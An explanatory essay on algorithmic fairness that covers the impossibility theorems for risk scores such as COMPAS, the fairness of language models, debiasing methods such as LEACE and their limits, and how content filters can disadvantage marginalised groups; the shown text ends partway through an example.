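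Room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal, but the program still does much better in room A.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
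| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

Hedden considers eleven criteria and finds that this program violates all of them except calibration. Since the program is plainly fair to the people in both rooms, he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

A single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim of necessity, so the argument refutes the view that unequal error rates are unfair by definition. It doesn't show that the gaps in COMPAS were harmless. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room number, is tied to a history of oppression and affects people's circumstances. He also accepts that violating a fairness criterion may be evidence of unfairness.

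*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives the chance for that coin, whereas a defendant's COMPAS score is based on what happened to other people with similar answers. If the questionnaire leaves out something that sets him apart from them, he has a complaint that nobody in room B has.

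Even calibration can conflict with another plausible requirement, that predictions not use group membership. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, but everybody in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and everybody in room B has a 0.3 chance. The only way to give calibrated scores is to judge people by their room. If the rooms were races, many people would call that discrimination. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and drop the rule against using group membership.

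### The cost of enforcing equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that enforcing these criteria can hurt the people they are meant to protect. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone.

In the paper's example, which uses the Broward County data, a court detains defendants whose risk of violent reoffending is above 25 per cent. This means society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. About 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white ones had a new arrest for violence, so more Black defendants are near or above the threshold, and their false positive rate is higher. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalise the false positive rates is a threshold of 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white ones. (One sentence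 in the paper swaps the two figures, but its explanation makes the direction clear.) The court would then detain white defendants with a 20 per cent risk and release Black defendants with a 30 per cent risk. If most victims of violence belong to the same community as the offender, Black communities would suffer more crime.

They also show that a false positive rate can improve without anyone being treated better. In the earlier example, the program wrongly flagged 100 of the 500 people in the first group who didn't reoffend. Suppose the police start arresting people in this group for trivial drug offences, and bring in 500 more low-risk people, none of whom reoffend. The false positive rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, though the same 100 people are in jail and 500 others now have an arrest record.

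Making the predictions worse can also lower the false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the distinctions between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants until their rate matched that of white defendants, but by then the scores were barely better than random guesses.

These are good reasons not to treat equal error rates as a goal in itself. But the case for a single threshold assumes that risk estimates are accurate, and Corbett-Davies and Goel admit that arrest records can overstate the risk posed by Black defendants, especially for minor crimes. It also assumes that detention harms everyone equally. They accept that different thresholds may be right when the harm differs between people, or when a decision affects the rest of society, as in university admissions.

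They also don't think calibration is enough. A bank could score people only by their neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, and use the scores to refuse loans to creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas. The scores would still be calibrated if Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often.

Ignoring group membership can also be unfair. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who assumed that the same score meant the same risk for both sexes would treat women too harshly.

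### Nearly equal

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few people would call a filter unjust because its error rates differed by one percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a program can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. The practical question is how close to equal the base rates, or how close to perfect the predictions, have to be.

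Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that a small tolerance makes a large difference. They first looked at false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to *γ*, and base rates differ by *δ*, the share of all possible combinations of false positive and false negative rates that meet the conditions is

4*γ*/*δ* − 4*γ*²/*δ*².

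With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and base rates 20 points apart, this is three-quarters of the combinations. (The formula applies when *δ* is at least 2*γ*.) Replacing accuracy with PPV again produced many solutions for base rates less than 20 points apart.

For example, the base rates in Broward County were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If a program had a positive predictive value of 67.5 per cent and a false negative rate of 45 per cent for Black defendants, and 62.5 and 40 per cent for white defendants, the equation would give false positive rates of 27.6 and 23.0 per cent. None of the three gaps would be larger than 5 percentage points.

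Bell and colleagues also looked for such solutions in real datasets, requiring 30 per cent of the selected people to be false positives. These are some of their results.

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, four racial groups | 42% to 50% | any |
| Travel time to work in New York, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
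| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian-language exam, girls and boys | 4% and 11% | none |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban pupils | 27% and 9% | none |

The fourth row shows that a small difference in base rates doesn't guarantee a solution. Solutions are more common when the base rates are near 50 per cent.

These results are weaker than they look because Bell and colleagues searched for suitable sets of people using the true outcomes, which a court doesn't have when it makes a decision. They showed that the fairness definitions can be met together, but a program working from a questionnaire might never find a set of people that meets them.

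Better predictions also narrow the gap in false positive rates. In the example with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, raising PPV to 95 per cent and cutting FNR to 5 per cent reduces the false positive rates from 20 and 5 per cent to 5 and 1.25 per cent. The gap falls from 15 percentage points to less than 4. Exact equality is still impossible, but far fewer people are wrongly flagged. A court could also narrow a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group, which is known as levelling down.

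### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". Johnson, who argued that algorithms can't be value-free, takes the theorems to mean that there is no such thing as an unbiased program. That conclusion is right if "unbiased" means satisfying every criterion at once, but it doesn't follow that every program is unjust or that all the criteria are equally good.

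Mapmakers have a similar problem. Mathematicians have proved that no flat map of the world can keep both areas and angles correct. Sailors need correct angles to plot a course, while people comparing the sizes of countries need correct areas. Geography is still objective despite this limit, and a map that places a city in the wrong country is still wrong.

People can also justify preferring one fairness criterion by how the scores are used or whether the labels are trusted. If a high-risk rating sends people to jail, false positives are the main danger to them. If it gets them a place on a drug treatment programme, false negative rates matter more, because people wrongly rated low-risk miss out on treatment. If judges read the scores as probabilities, calibration is essential. If nobody trusts the labels, criteria that rely on them lose much of their value, which strengthens the case for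 demographic parity.

*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) turns such reasons into a procedure called the Fairness Compass. It leads developers to a fairness criterion through a series of questions and records their answers so that others can challenge them.

Their example of an insurer checking for fraud shows why the theorems do not justify many gaps between groups. A third of claims from men and a third from women are fraudulent, but the program correctly clears 79 per cent of men's honest claims and only 57 per cent of women's. Because the base rates of fraud are equal, no theorem makes this gap unavoidable.

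People may still disagree about how many unnecessary detentions are worth one prevented crime. A procedure can also be objectionable even if it satisfies a fairness criterion. A court that detained people by tossing a coin would meet demographic parity and have equal error rates across groups, but defendants would rightly object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints that compare one person's treatment with another's from complaints that don't, and the defendants' objection is of the second kind.

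The theorems support part of what Waseem and colleagues argued, since no program can avoid every complaint of bias when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Unlike that argument, though, the proofs don't depend on errors in the labels or on the designers' social position.

### Language models

A program like COMPAS makes one kind of prediction about one kind of person, whereas people use language models for many tasks, from sorting job applications to writing emails. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes two ways to measure fairness in these models. Researchers can compare a model's outputs for different groups, or compare the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs.

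In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024, revised 2025), Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue that passing such tests doesn't make a model fair. They review the established fairness criteria and conclude that no general-purpose model can satisfy even one important criterion across all its uses.

Group fairness criteria need a definite population, and a language model has none. Suppose a comment filter built on a language model wrongly hides 2 per cent of serious harmless comments and 20 per cent of joking ones, whoever writes them. At one newspaper, jokes make up a tenth of the harmless comments in both African American English (AAE) and mainstream English, so the false positive rate is 3.8 per cent for each. At another, jokes make up 40 per cent of the harmless AAE comments but still a tenth of the mainstream English ones, so the rate for AAE is 9.2 per cent. The same model therefore has equal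 false positive rates at only one of the newspapers.

Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar people are, and the right measure depends on the task. Two people may be equally good accountants but have very different medical needs. Deleting information about people's groups doesn't work, because it can remove context that readers need. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story about a woman from Portugal who finds it easy to travel in South America, which readers can't explain without knowing her nationality.

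A rule that suits one request may also be wrong for another. In February 2024, Google's Gemini varied people's race and gender in pictures of historical soldiers and politicians, even when nearly all the real ones were white men.

Combining models can also violate demographic parity, even when each model satisfies it alone. Suppose two models each approve half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job. If applicants need both approvals, and the models approve the same men but different women, half of the men get through and none of the women do.

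These arguments are strong objections to advertising a language model as fair in general, but much weaker objections to measuring its fairness in a particular use. Anthis and colleagues recommend tests for specific settings, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved their claims mathematically or measured how far a model could partly satisfy the criteria. The second newspaper can't rely on the first newspaper's results, but it can still label a sample of its own comments, find the 9.2 per cent and try to reduce it.

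## What debiasing methods remove and what they leave

A newspaper that finds a gap in its filter's error rates can collect better labels or move a threshold. Many researchers have tried the more ambitious approach of removing information about gender, race or dialect from the model itself. Some of their methods provably remove what they target, but how much social bias they also remove depends heavily on the test used to measure it.

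### Word vectors

Before about 2018, most language software relied on word embeddings, also called word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program computes these numbers from the words that appear nearby, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied vectors of 300 numbers computed from Google News articles. Subtracting one vector from another can solve analogies. The difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "king" and "queen", but also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". The researchers used a program to generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers about each. For 29 of the analogies, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", at least half the workers thought the pair reflected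 a gender stereotype.

Gender turned out to lie mostly along one direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracted one word from the other, and found the direction that best accounted for all ten differences. Call it *g*, a vector of length 1. To debias the vector *v* of a word that ought to be neutral, they subtract the part of it that points along *g*:

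*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*g*)*g*.

*v*·*g* is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender. The full method also rescales each neutral vector to length 1 and adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both.

Suppose each vector has only three numbers. The first measures gender, so *g* = (1, 0, 0). The second is high for words that often appear in writing about caring for people, and the third reflects something unrelated. If the vector for "nurse" is *v* = (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), then *v*·*g* = 0.5, so *v*′ = (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) − 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.6, 0.6).

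| Word | Original vector | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.4, 0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.5, 0.7) |
| captain | (−0.5, −0.6, 0.6) | (0, −0.6, 0.6) |
| architect | (−0.4, −0.5, 0.7) | (0, −0.5, 0.7) |

The gender number is now zero for every word, so the bias is zero by this measure. But the second number is still positive for "nurse" and "receptionist" and negative for "captain" and "architect". A program that sorted the words by that number would put them in the same two groups as before.

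The same thing happens with real vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "she" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "he", and used a program to sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original lean 99.9 per cent of the time before projection and 92.5 per cent after, when chance would give 50. A second method, which confines gender to one number while the vectors are being computed, reduced the match from 100 to 85.6 per cent. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted their original lean with 98.3 per cent accuracy before projection and 88.9 per cent after. A program that ranks CVs could learn from the same patterns, even if no CV contained "he" or "she".

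Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods mostly hide bias instead of removing it. That is fair if the methods were expected to remove every trace of gender from the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues had partly foreseen the problem, though. They noticed that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and calculated that gender accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball". They also pointed out that some of these links are legitimate, such as the one between "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are related for other reasons. In the example, deleting the second number would break up the clusters but also delete part of the meaning of "nurse". The 92.5 per cent therefore reflects both stereotypes and ordinary meaning. It also applies only to the 1,000 most strongly gendered words, and Gonen and Goldberg did not test a program that ranks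 CVs.

### Training against an adversary

Projection works only on the direction that somebody has specified. Adversarial debiasing leaves the search to a second program. While the newspaper's filter learns to spot abuse, the second program, the adversary, learns to guess from the filter's internal numbers whether a comment is in AAE. Training adjusts the filter to minimise

(error in spotting abuse) − *λ* × (adversary's error),

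so the filter's total goes down when the adversary gets worse. The developers choose *λ*, which sets how much abuse-spotting they will give up to confuse the adversary. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, they may announce that the filter no longer contains information about dialect.

If an adversary detects no remaining bias, a larger program or one of a different kind still might. Gonen and Goldberg expected an adversarial method for word vectors to leave the same clusters as the two methods they tested, because it used the same definition of gender bias, but they didn't test it.

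Some researchers limited both the edit that removes a concept and the predictor used to recover it, so that they could say more about the result. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one such method, RLACE, as a game in which a linear predictor is trained to recover a concept, such as gender, and an edit that can delete only a limited number of directions is chosen to prevent this.

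### Erasure with a proof

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaced the game with a formula, called least-squares concept erasure. A linear predictor multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. After erasure, no linear predictor can guess the concept from the vector better than it could by giving the same answer every time.

"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess at identifying the group from a vector if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. The usual loss formulas are convex, so the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. The predictor therefore can't do better on the real vectors than it would if each were replaced by its group's average.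 If the averages are identical, the predictor would then get the same input every time and could only make a constant guess. Many edits would make the averages equal, including setting every vector to zero. Of these, LEACE changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance.

In the three-number example, let "nurse" and "receptionist" be one group and "captain" and "architect" the other. Projection left these groups with different averages, (0, 0.55, 0.65) and (0, −0.55, 0.65). Applying LEACE to the original vectors gives the following.

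| Word | After LEACE |
|---|---|
| nurse | (0.05, 0.05, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (−0.05, −0.05, 0.7) |
| captain | (−0.05, −0.05, 0.6) |
| architect | (0.05, 0.05, 0.7) |

Both groups now average (0, 0, 0.65), and no weighted sum of the three numbers can separate them. But a program that can multiply can still separate them. Subtracting 0.65 from the third number and multiplying the result by the first gives a negative number for "nurse" and "receptionist" and a positive number for "captain" and "architect". Neural networks can learn rules like this. Belrose and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover such predictors, and they conjecture that nobody can block all of them without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

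The researchers tested the method on short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turned each biography into a vector. After erasure, linear classifiers could guess a person's gender no better than chance. The researchers then measured how accurately a linear classifier recognised people's professions. For each profession, they compared the share of women it classified correctly with the share of men, and combined the differences into one figure. Erasure reduced this figure from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

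Refitting the profession classifier to the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but it also widened the gap again to 0.158, so the reduction in the gap fell from 58 per cent to 20 per cent. This matters because people who download debiased vectors usually train their own classifiers on them.

### Why some of the gap survives

The gap can remain after erasure because erasure equalises men's and women's averages over the whole dataset, whereas the gap compares men and women within a profession. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80 per cent of the women but 20 per cent of the men are nurses. Suppose also that a linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons of either gender. The women's average is then 0.8 and the men's is 0.2.

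Erasing gender forces the average scores for men and women to be equal. The score must then either stop distinguishing nurses from surgeons, which would make it useless, or differ between men and women in the same profession. For example, adding 0.6 to every man's score would raise the men's average from 0.2 to 0.8, the same as the women's, but a male nurse would then score 1.6 and a female nurse 1.

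*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that when two yes-or-no labels are associated in a dataset, as profession and gender can be, no edit that keeps a linear signal for one (the task label) can hide the other both in the whole dataset and among people with the same task label. This is a linear version of the conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates.

The researchers checked the result on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without one. After LEACE, a program that tried to detect tubes across the whole dataset did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. An auditor who ran only that test would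 have approved the data, but programs could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers' own method erases the information separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the performance that linear classifiers had lost on the medical task, but it gives up the guarantee for the dataset as a whole.

So someone has to decide which of the two guarantees matters more, specify the concept to erase, and label examples of it. To erase dialect, the newspaper needs a dialect label for each comment it uses to fit the method, and the result doesn't address bias involving religion or disability. Erasing dialect could even hurt AAE speakers, because the filter would have to treat a phrase the same way in both dialects even if it is a joke in AAE and a threat in mainstream English.

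Waseem and colleagues objected to treating bias as a finite quantity that researchers can isolate and minimise. LEACE does isolate a quantity, the linear information about a concept that someone chose, and reduces it to zero on the data used to fit the method. But a filter that lacks this information can still be unfair.

### Prejudice that human feedback leaves in place

Companies usually train their chatbots on people's ratings of possible answers, which makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Raters mark down openly racist answers, so models learn to avoid them. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested whether this training also removed the prejudice. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning anyone's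 race, and looked at what the models associated with the writers.

When the prompt mentioned Black people explicitly, the models trained on human feedback tended to describe them favourably. But the models associated African American English (AAE) with negative traits and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were more likely to convict AAE speakers and to sentence them to death. Human feedback had weakened the overt stereotypes but left the covert ones largely unchanged. As in Lim and Pérez-Ortiz's experiment on gender, asking a model to describe a group would reveal very little about how it treats that group's members.

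In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's biases persist when a user gives it a task in a prompt. They studied four open models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and contained "he" or "she", and the model had to say which person the pronoun meant. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model picked it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", first using the model's plain next-word predictions and then using multiple-choice prompts. Across occupations, the two sets of measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

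A correlation that high means that the same occupations still leaned the same way, though they may have leaned less. If a prompt halved every occupation's lean, the correlation would be exactly 1. With an ordinary multiple-choice prompt, the average lean in the larger Llama 3 model fell by more than half, from 22.0 to 9.9 per cent. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and social groups.

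### Lower scores in recent studies

The largest recent reduction comes from Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*. They studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, whereas most language models write from left to right. Their test asks questions about two people when the text doesn't contain the answer. It might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them was forgetful. The correct response is that nobody can tell, and the score is

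(stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / (all answers).

A model scores 1 if it always follows the stereotype, and 0 if it always answers "can't tell" or names each person equally often. The model LLaDA averaged 0.171 over 11 kinds of bias, and its worst score was 0.465, for age.

The researchers then trained LLaDA on the right answers to 10,000 other questions from the same test. In one version, they also penalized the model when it gave different probabilities to words for contrasting groups, such as "man" and "woman".

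| Training | Average score | Score for age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | 0.465 |
| Right answers | 0.030 | 0.118 |
| Right answers and penalty | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Model's own later guesses | 0.108 | 0.301 |
| Model's own later guesses and penalty | 0.015 | 0.062 |

The debiased models showed no significant loss on tests of instruction following and general knowledge. This is good evidence that reducing a bias score doesn't always make a model less useful.

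This result is weaker evidence about bias in general, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. A model could score 0 by learning to answer "can't tell" whenever a question in this format doesn't give enough information. That answer is correct here, but it doesn't show how the model would rank job applicants. The scores also depended on settings that people normally choose for speed, such as how many blanks to fill at once. Across 24 combinations of settings, each original model's score varied by more than 40 per cent, and debiasing did not reliably remove the variation. After training on the right answers, LLaDA was the least biased of three models under some settings and the most biased under others.

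Another approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output as it writes. In the best version tested in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026), the model proposes a word, and a second program scores it for fairness and fluency. If the fairness score is too low, the program returns an explanation of the problem and the model tries again. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model, the average fairness score rose from 0.52 to 0.92 when filling in one English word. It rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 for 20-word passages, though only ten were tested.

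GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, both while the text was being written and for the final scores, so part of the gain may come from the model producing text that suits its own scoring. In a passage about nurses looking to a new surgeon, the original continued with "him" and scored 0.3 for fairness, while the corrected version used "her" and scored 1. Either pronoun is fine in a single passage. If the method made every surgeon a woman, it would have replaced one bias with another, and scoring passages separately wouldn't reveal it. Raheem calls word-by-word debiasing "a patch, not a cure", because a model that associates a group with incompetence can express this without any word the judge would flag.

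*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) tested edits to messages about climate change that language models had written for men or women, or for people of different ages. An index measured how persuasive the wording was, using signs of agency, certainty and command. Rule-based edits cut the average gap on this index between the men's and women's messages from 0.727 to 0.309. Yet when three language models compared the messages for assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth, all three rated them as more different than before. Two of these models had played no part in producing or choosing the edits. The index also did not measure warmth, although the messages for women had used warmer words even before the edits.

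The two outside judges often disagreed about individual pairs of messages, giving identical ratings between 25 and 69 per cent of the time, depending on what they were rating. They agreed much more about the direction of change. When Islam used a different procedure, which accepted an edit only if a separate judge saw an improvement, both outside judges found smaller differences on average. But the improvements were only about 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, and Islam doesn't claim that a reader would notice them.

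### Whether reductions carry over

A method that lowers one bias score should also lower others if it has changed something general about the model. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an unusually direct comparison because it applies several methods to the same model and tests each on three benchmarks.

One debiasing method changes values inside the model. It first identifies words that skew the model's predictions about people, such as "nurturing" for gender. It then estimates how much each unit in the input to the model's final layer contributes to the skew, and fixes the units that contribute most at a constant value. The forward version finds units that affect the model's prediction of a person's group from such a word. The backward version starts with the group and finds units that affect which words the model then produces.

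The results below are for Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The first column is the share of gender questions on which the model chose a stereotyped word over an opposite one, such as "soft" over "determined" in a sentence comparing girls with boys. A score of 50 per cent means it chose each equally often. The second column is the gap between stereotyped and opposite choices of pronoun. The last two are accuracy on questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer and on questions that it does.

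| Method | Stereotyped word | Pronoun gap (points) | Open questions | Answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 25.3 | 54.5% | 91.2% |
| Instruction to be fair | 81.9% | 16.2 | 75.1% | 86.1% |
| Checking its own first answer | 78.0% | 71.2 | 87.7% | 73.0% |
| Fixed units, forward version | 68.8% | 5.1 | 66.5% | 88.9% |
| Fixed units, backward version | 69.8% | 1.0 | 74.5% | 89.0% |

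The third method nearly tripled the pronoun gap and made the model much worse at questions with a clear answer. Anyone who had tested only the open questions would still have chosen it, because it had the highest accuracy on them. The instruction to be fair helped with pronouns and open questions but made the model prefer stereotyped words slightly more often.

Fixing the units reduced bias on all three tests and lowered the score on the answered questions by only about two points. The pronoun gap shrank by 80 per cent in one version and 96 per cent in the other, but the preference for stereotyped words moved less than a third of the way towards an even split.

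A small gap can also mean that debiasing has damaged the model, since a model that produced only random words would have no gap. An older method of the same general kind reduced the pronoun gap in a smaller Llama model from 91.4 points to 0.25, but the model then chose neither pronoun 13 per cent of the time.

Developers can therefore reduce some measured biases by 80 per cent or more, especially in pronoun choices and in answers to questions that the text leaves open. The gap in recognising men's and women's professions fell by only a fifth once the classifier was refitted, and the prejudice against AAE speakers remained after training on human feedback. A method that reduces bias on one test sometimes also reduces it on another test of the same model, but it can make the second result worse. Most of these experiments used small or older models, and none measured the effect on real decisions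 about people. If the newspaper adopts one of these methods, it will still need to count how many harmless AAE comments its own filter hides before and after the change.

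## When reducing bias harms marginalised groups

Some attempts to make a system safer or fairer leave a marginalised group worse off. A filter meant to protect a group from abuse may delete that group's own writing. A program may close a gap between two groups by serving one worse. A model instructed to treat everybody alike may ignore a difference that matters, such as a religious duty to cover one's hair. The cause of the harm determines how far such cases count against debiasing.

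### Filters that remove harmless text

Detoxifying a language model means making it less likely to produce insults, slurs and threats. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. One method trained the model further on harmless comments. Two others steered its word choices away from text that a second program rated as toxic. The last had the model write ten continuations and kept the least toxic one.

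The researchers then measured how well the model still predicted ordinary tweets. They used perplexity, which is 20 if the model gives each word of a text a probability of 1 in 20, so lower is better. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The comparison between dialects is cleaner, because each African American English (AAE) tweet had an equivalent in white-aligned English. Even before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions. As the researchers strengthened the other steering method, the ratio rose to almost 400. The ratio exaggerates the change, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty per word, −log *p*. But the average extra penalty on AAE still grew five- or sixfold, from 1.1 to 6.0 per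 word.

Crowd workers saw a similar pattern in the models' writing. They read the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and compared continuations by the original and detoxified models. The detoxified models were less toxic, but they wrote worse continuations for AAE openings than for white-aligned ones and were especially likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators who don't know AAE often mistake it for abuse, as Sap and colleagues found. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the words that name them appear unusually often in toxic comments. A program trained on these labels learns to avoid the dialect and those words along with the insults. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for instance, would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

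Developers train models very differently now, so the exact ratios are out of date, but they still filter by word lists and toxicity scores. They often filter the training text itself, and *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports and related papers, sorts their methods into eight kinds.

One of the best-known filters is the list of banned words used to filter C4, a large collection of web text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. A program estimated each document's most likely dialect.

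| Dialect | Documents removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Only 0.07 per cent of the documents left in C4 were in AAE. These figures imply that the share would have been only about 0.11 per cent without the list, so most of the shortage had other causes, such as which sites the collection covers and which dialect people choose for a web page. The program used to identify dialect was also trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged longer documents.

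### The 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues published a broader audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, in June 2026. They tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. Two of the filters were classifiers, and the other two were a list of slurs and the list of sexual terms that C4's makers used. The researchers ran all seven on sentences from web pages and compared how often each flagged mentions of different groups.

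| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 0.9 |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |

The same four systems also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 30.1 per cent of the sentences about women and 19.4 per cent of those about men.

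These percentages are hard to interpret because Stranisci and colleagues describe them as shares of sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Selecting sentences this way can create a gap by itself. Suppose the list of sexual words treats both groups identically, flagging 10 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and the same number about cisgender people. If the other filters flag another 3 sentences about transgender people and another 11 about cisgender people, the list accounts for 10 of 13 flagged sentences about transgender people (77 per cent) and 10 of 21 about cisgender people (48 per cent), which almost exactly matches the published figures.

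The description may not be accurate either. If every sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, their flag rates would add up to at least 100 per cent, but for cisgender people they add up to 77 per cent. The audit is good evidence that these systems respond differently to sentences about different groups, but measuring the difference would require running them on a plain random sample.

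The list of sexual words flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences that mentioned Central America or its people, Qwen3Guard 98.7 per cent and Llama Guard 95.9 per cent. The Dolma classifier flagged 8.1 per cent, and the list of slurs 0.2 per cent. The first figure means that nearly all of these sentences contained a sexual term, which is unusual in writing about Central America. Stranisci and colleagues interpret the results as the erasure of a marginalised group, but a likelier explanation is that many of the sentences came from a few repetitive sources, such as pornographic adverts. The researchers could check this by reading them.

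Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that filters had flagged and 91.3 per cent of those that guardrails had flagged. In one case, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. However, the researchers had picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are probably harder than usual. The students agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.46).

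Some of their decisions are also debatable. They wanted to keep 22 sentences, including an advert for "call girls in Hyderabad", so that sex workers would remain visible, but marked 41 others for removal for treating sex workers as commodities. Another pair of readers might have sorted these sentences differently.

The audit also didn't test how filtering affects a model trained on the filtered text. A newspaper's filter silences a person when it hides their harmless comment, whereas a web page left out of a training set stays online. The harm comes later, if the model understands some people's language poorly or knows less about their lives. Xu and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2, but the audit doesn't show how large the effect is in a current model.

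### Making one group worse off

Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of lung cancers in white patients and 70 per cent in Black patients. Its developers want the two rates to be equal, and the easiest way is to lower the first to 70. The program is then fair by that measure, but if each group has 1,000 cancers, it misses 200 more in white patients than before and finds no more in Black patients.

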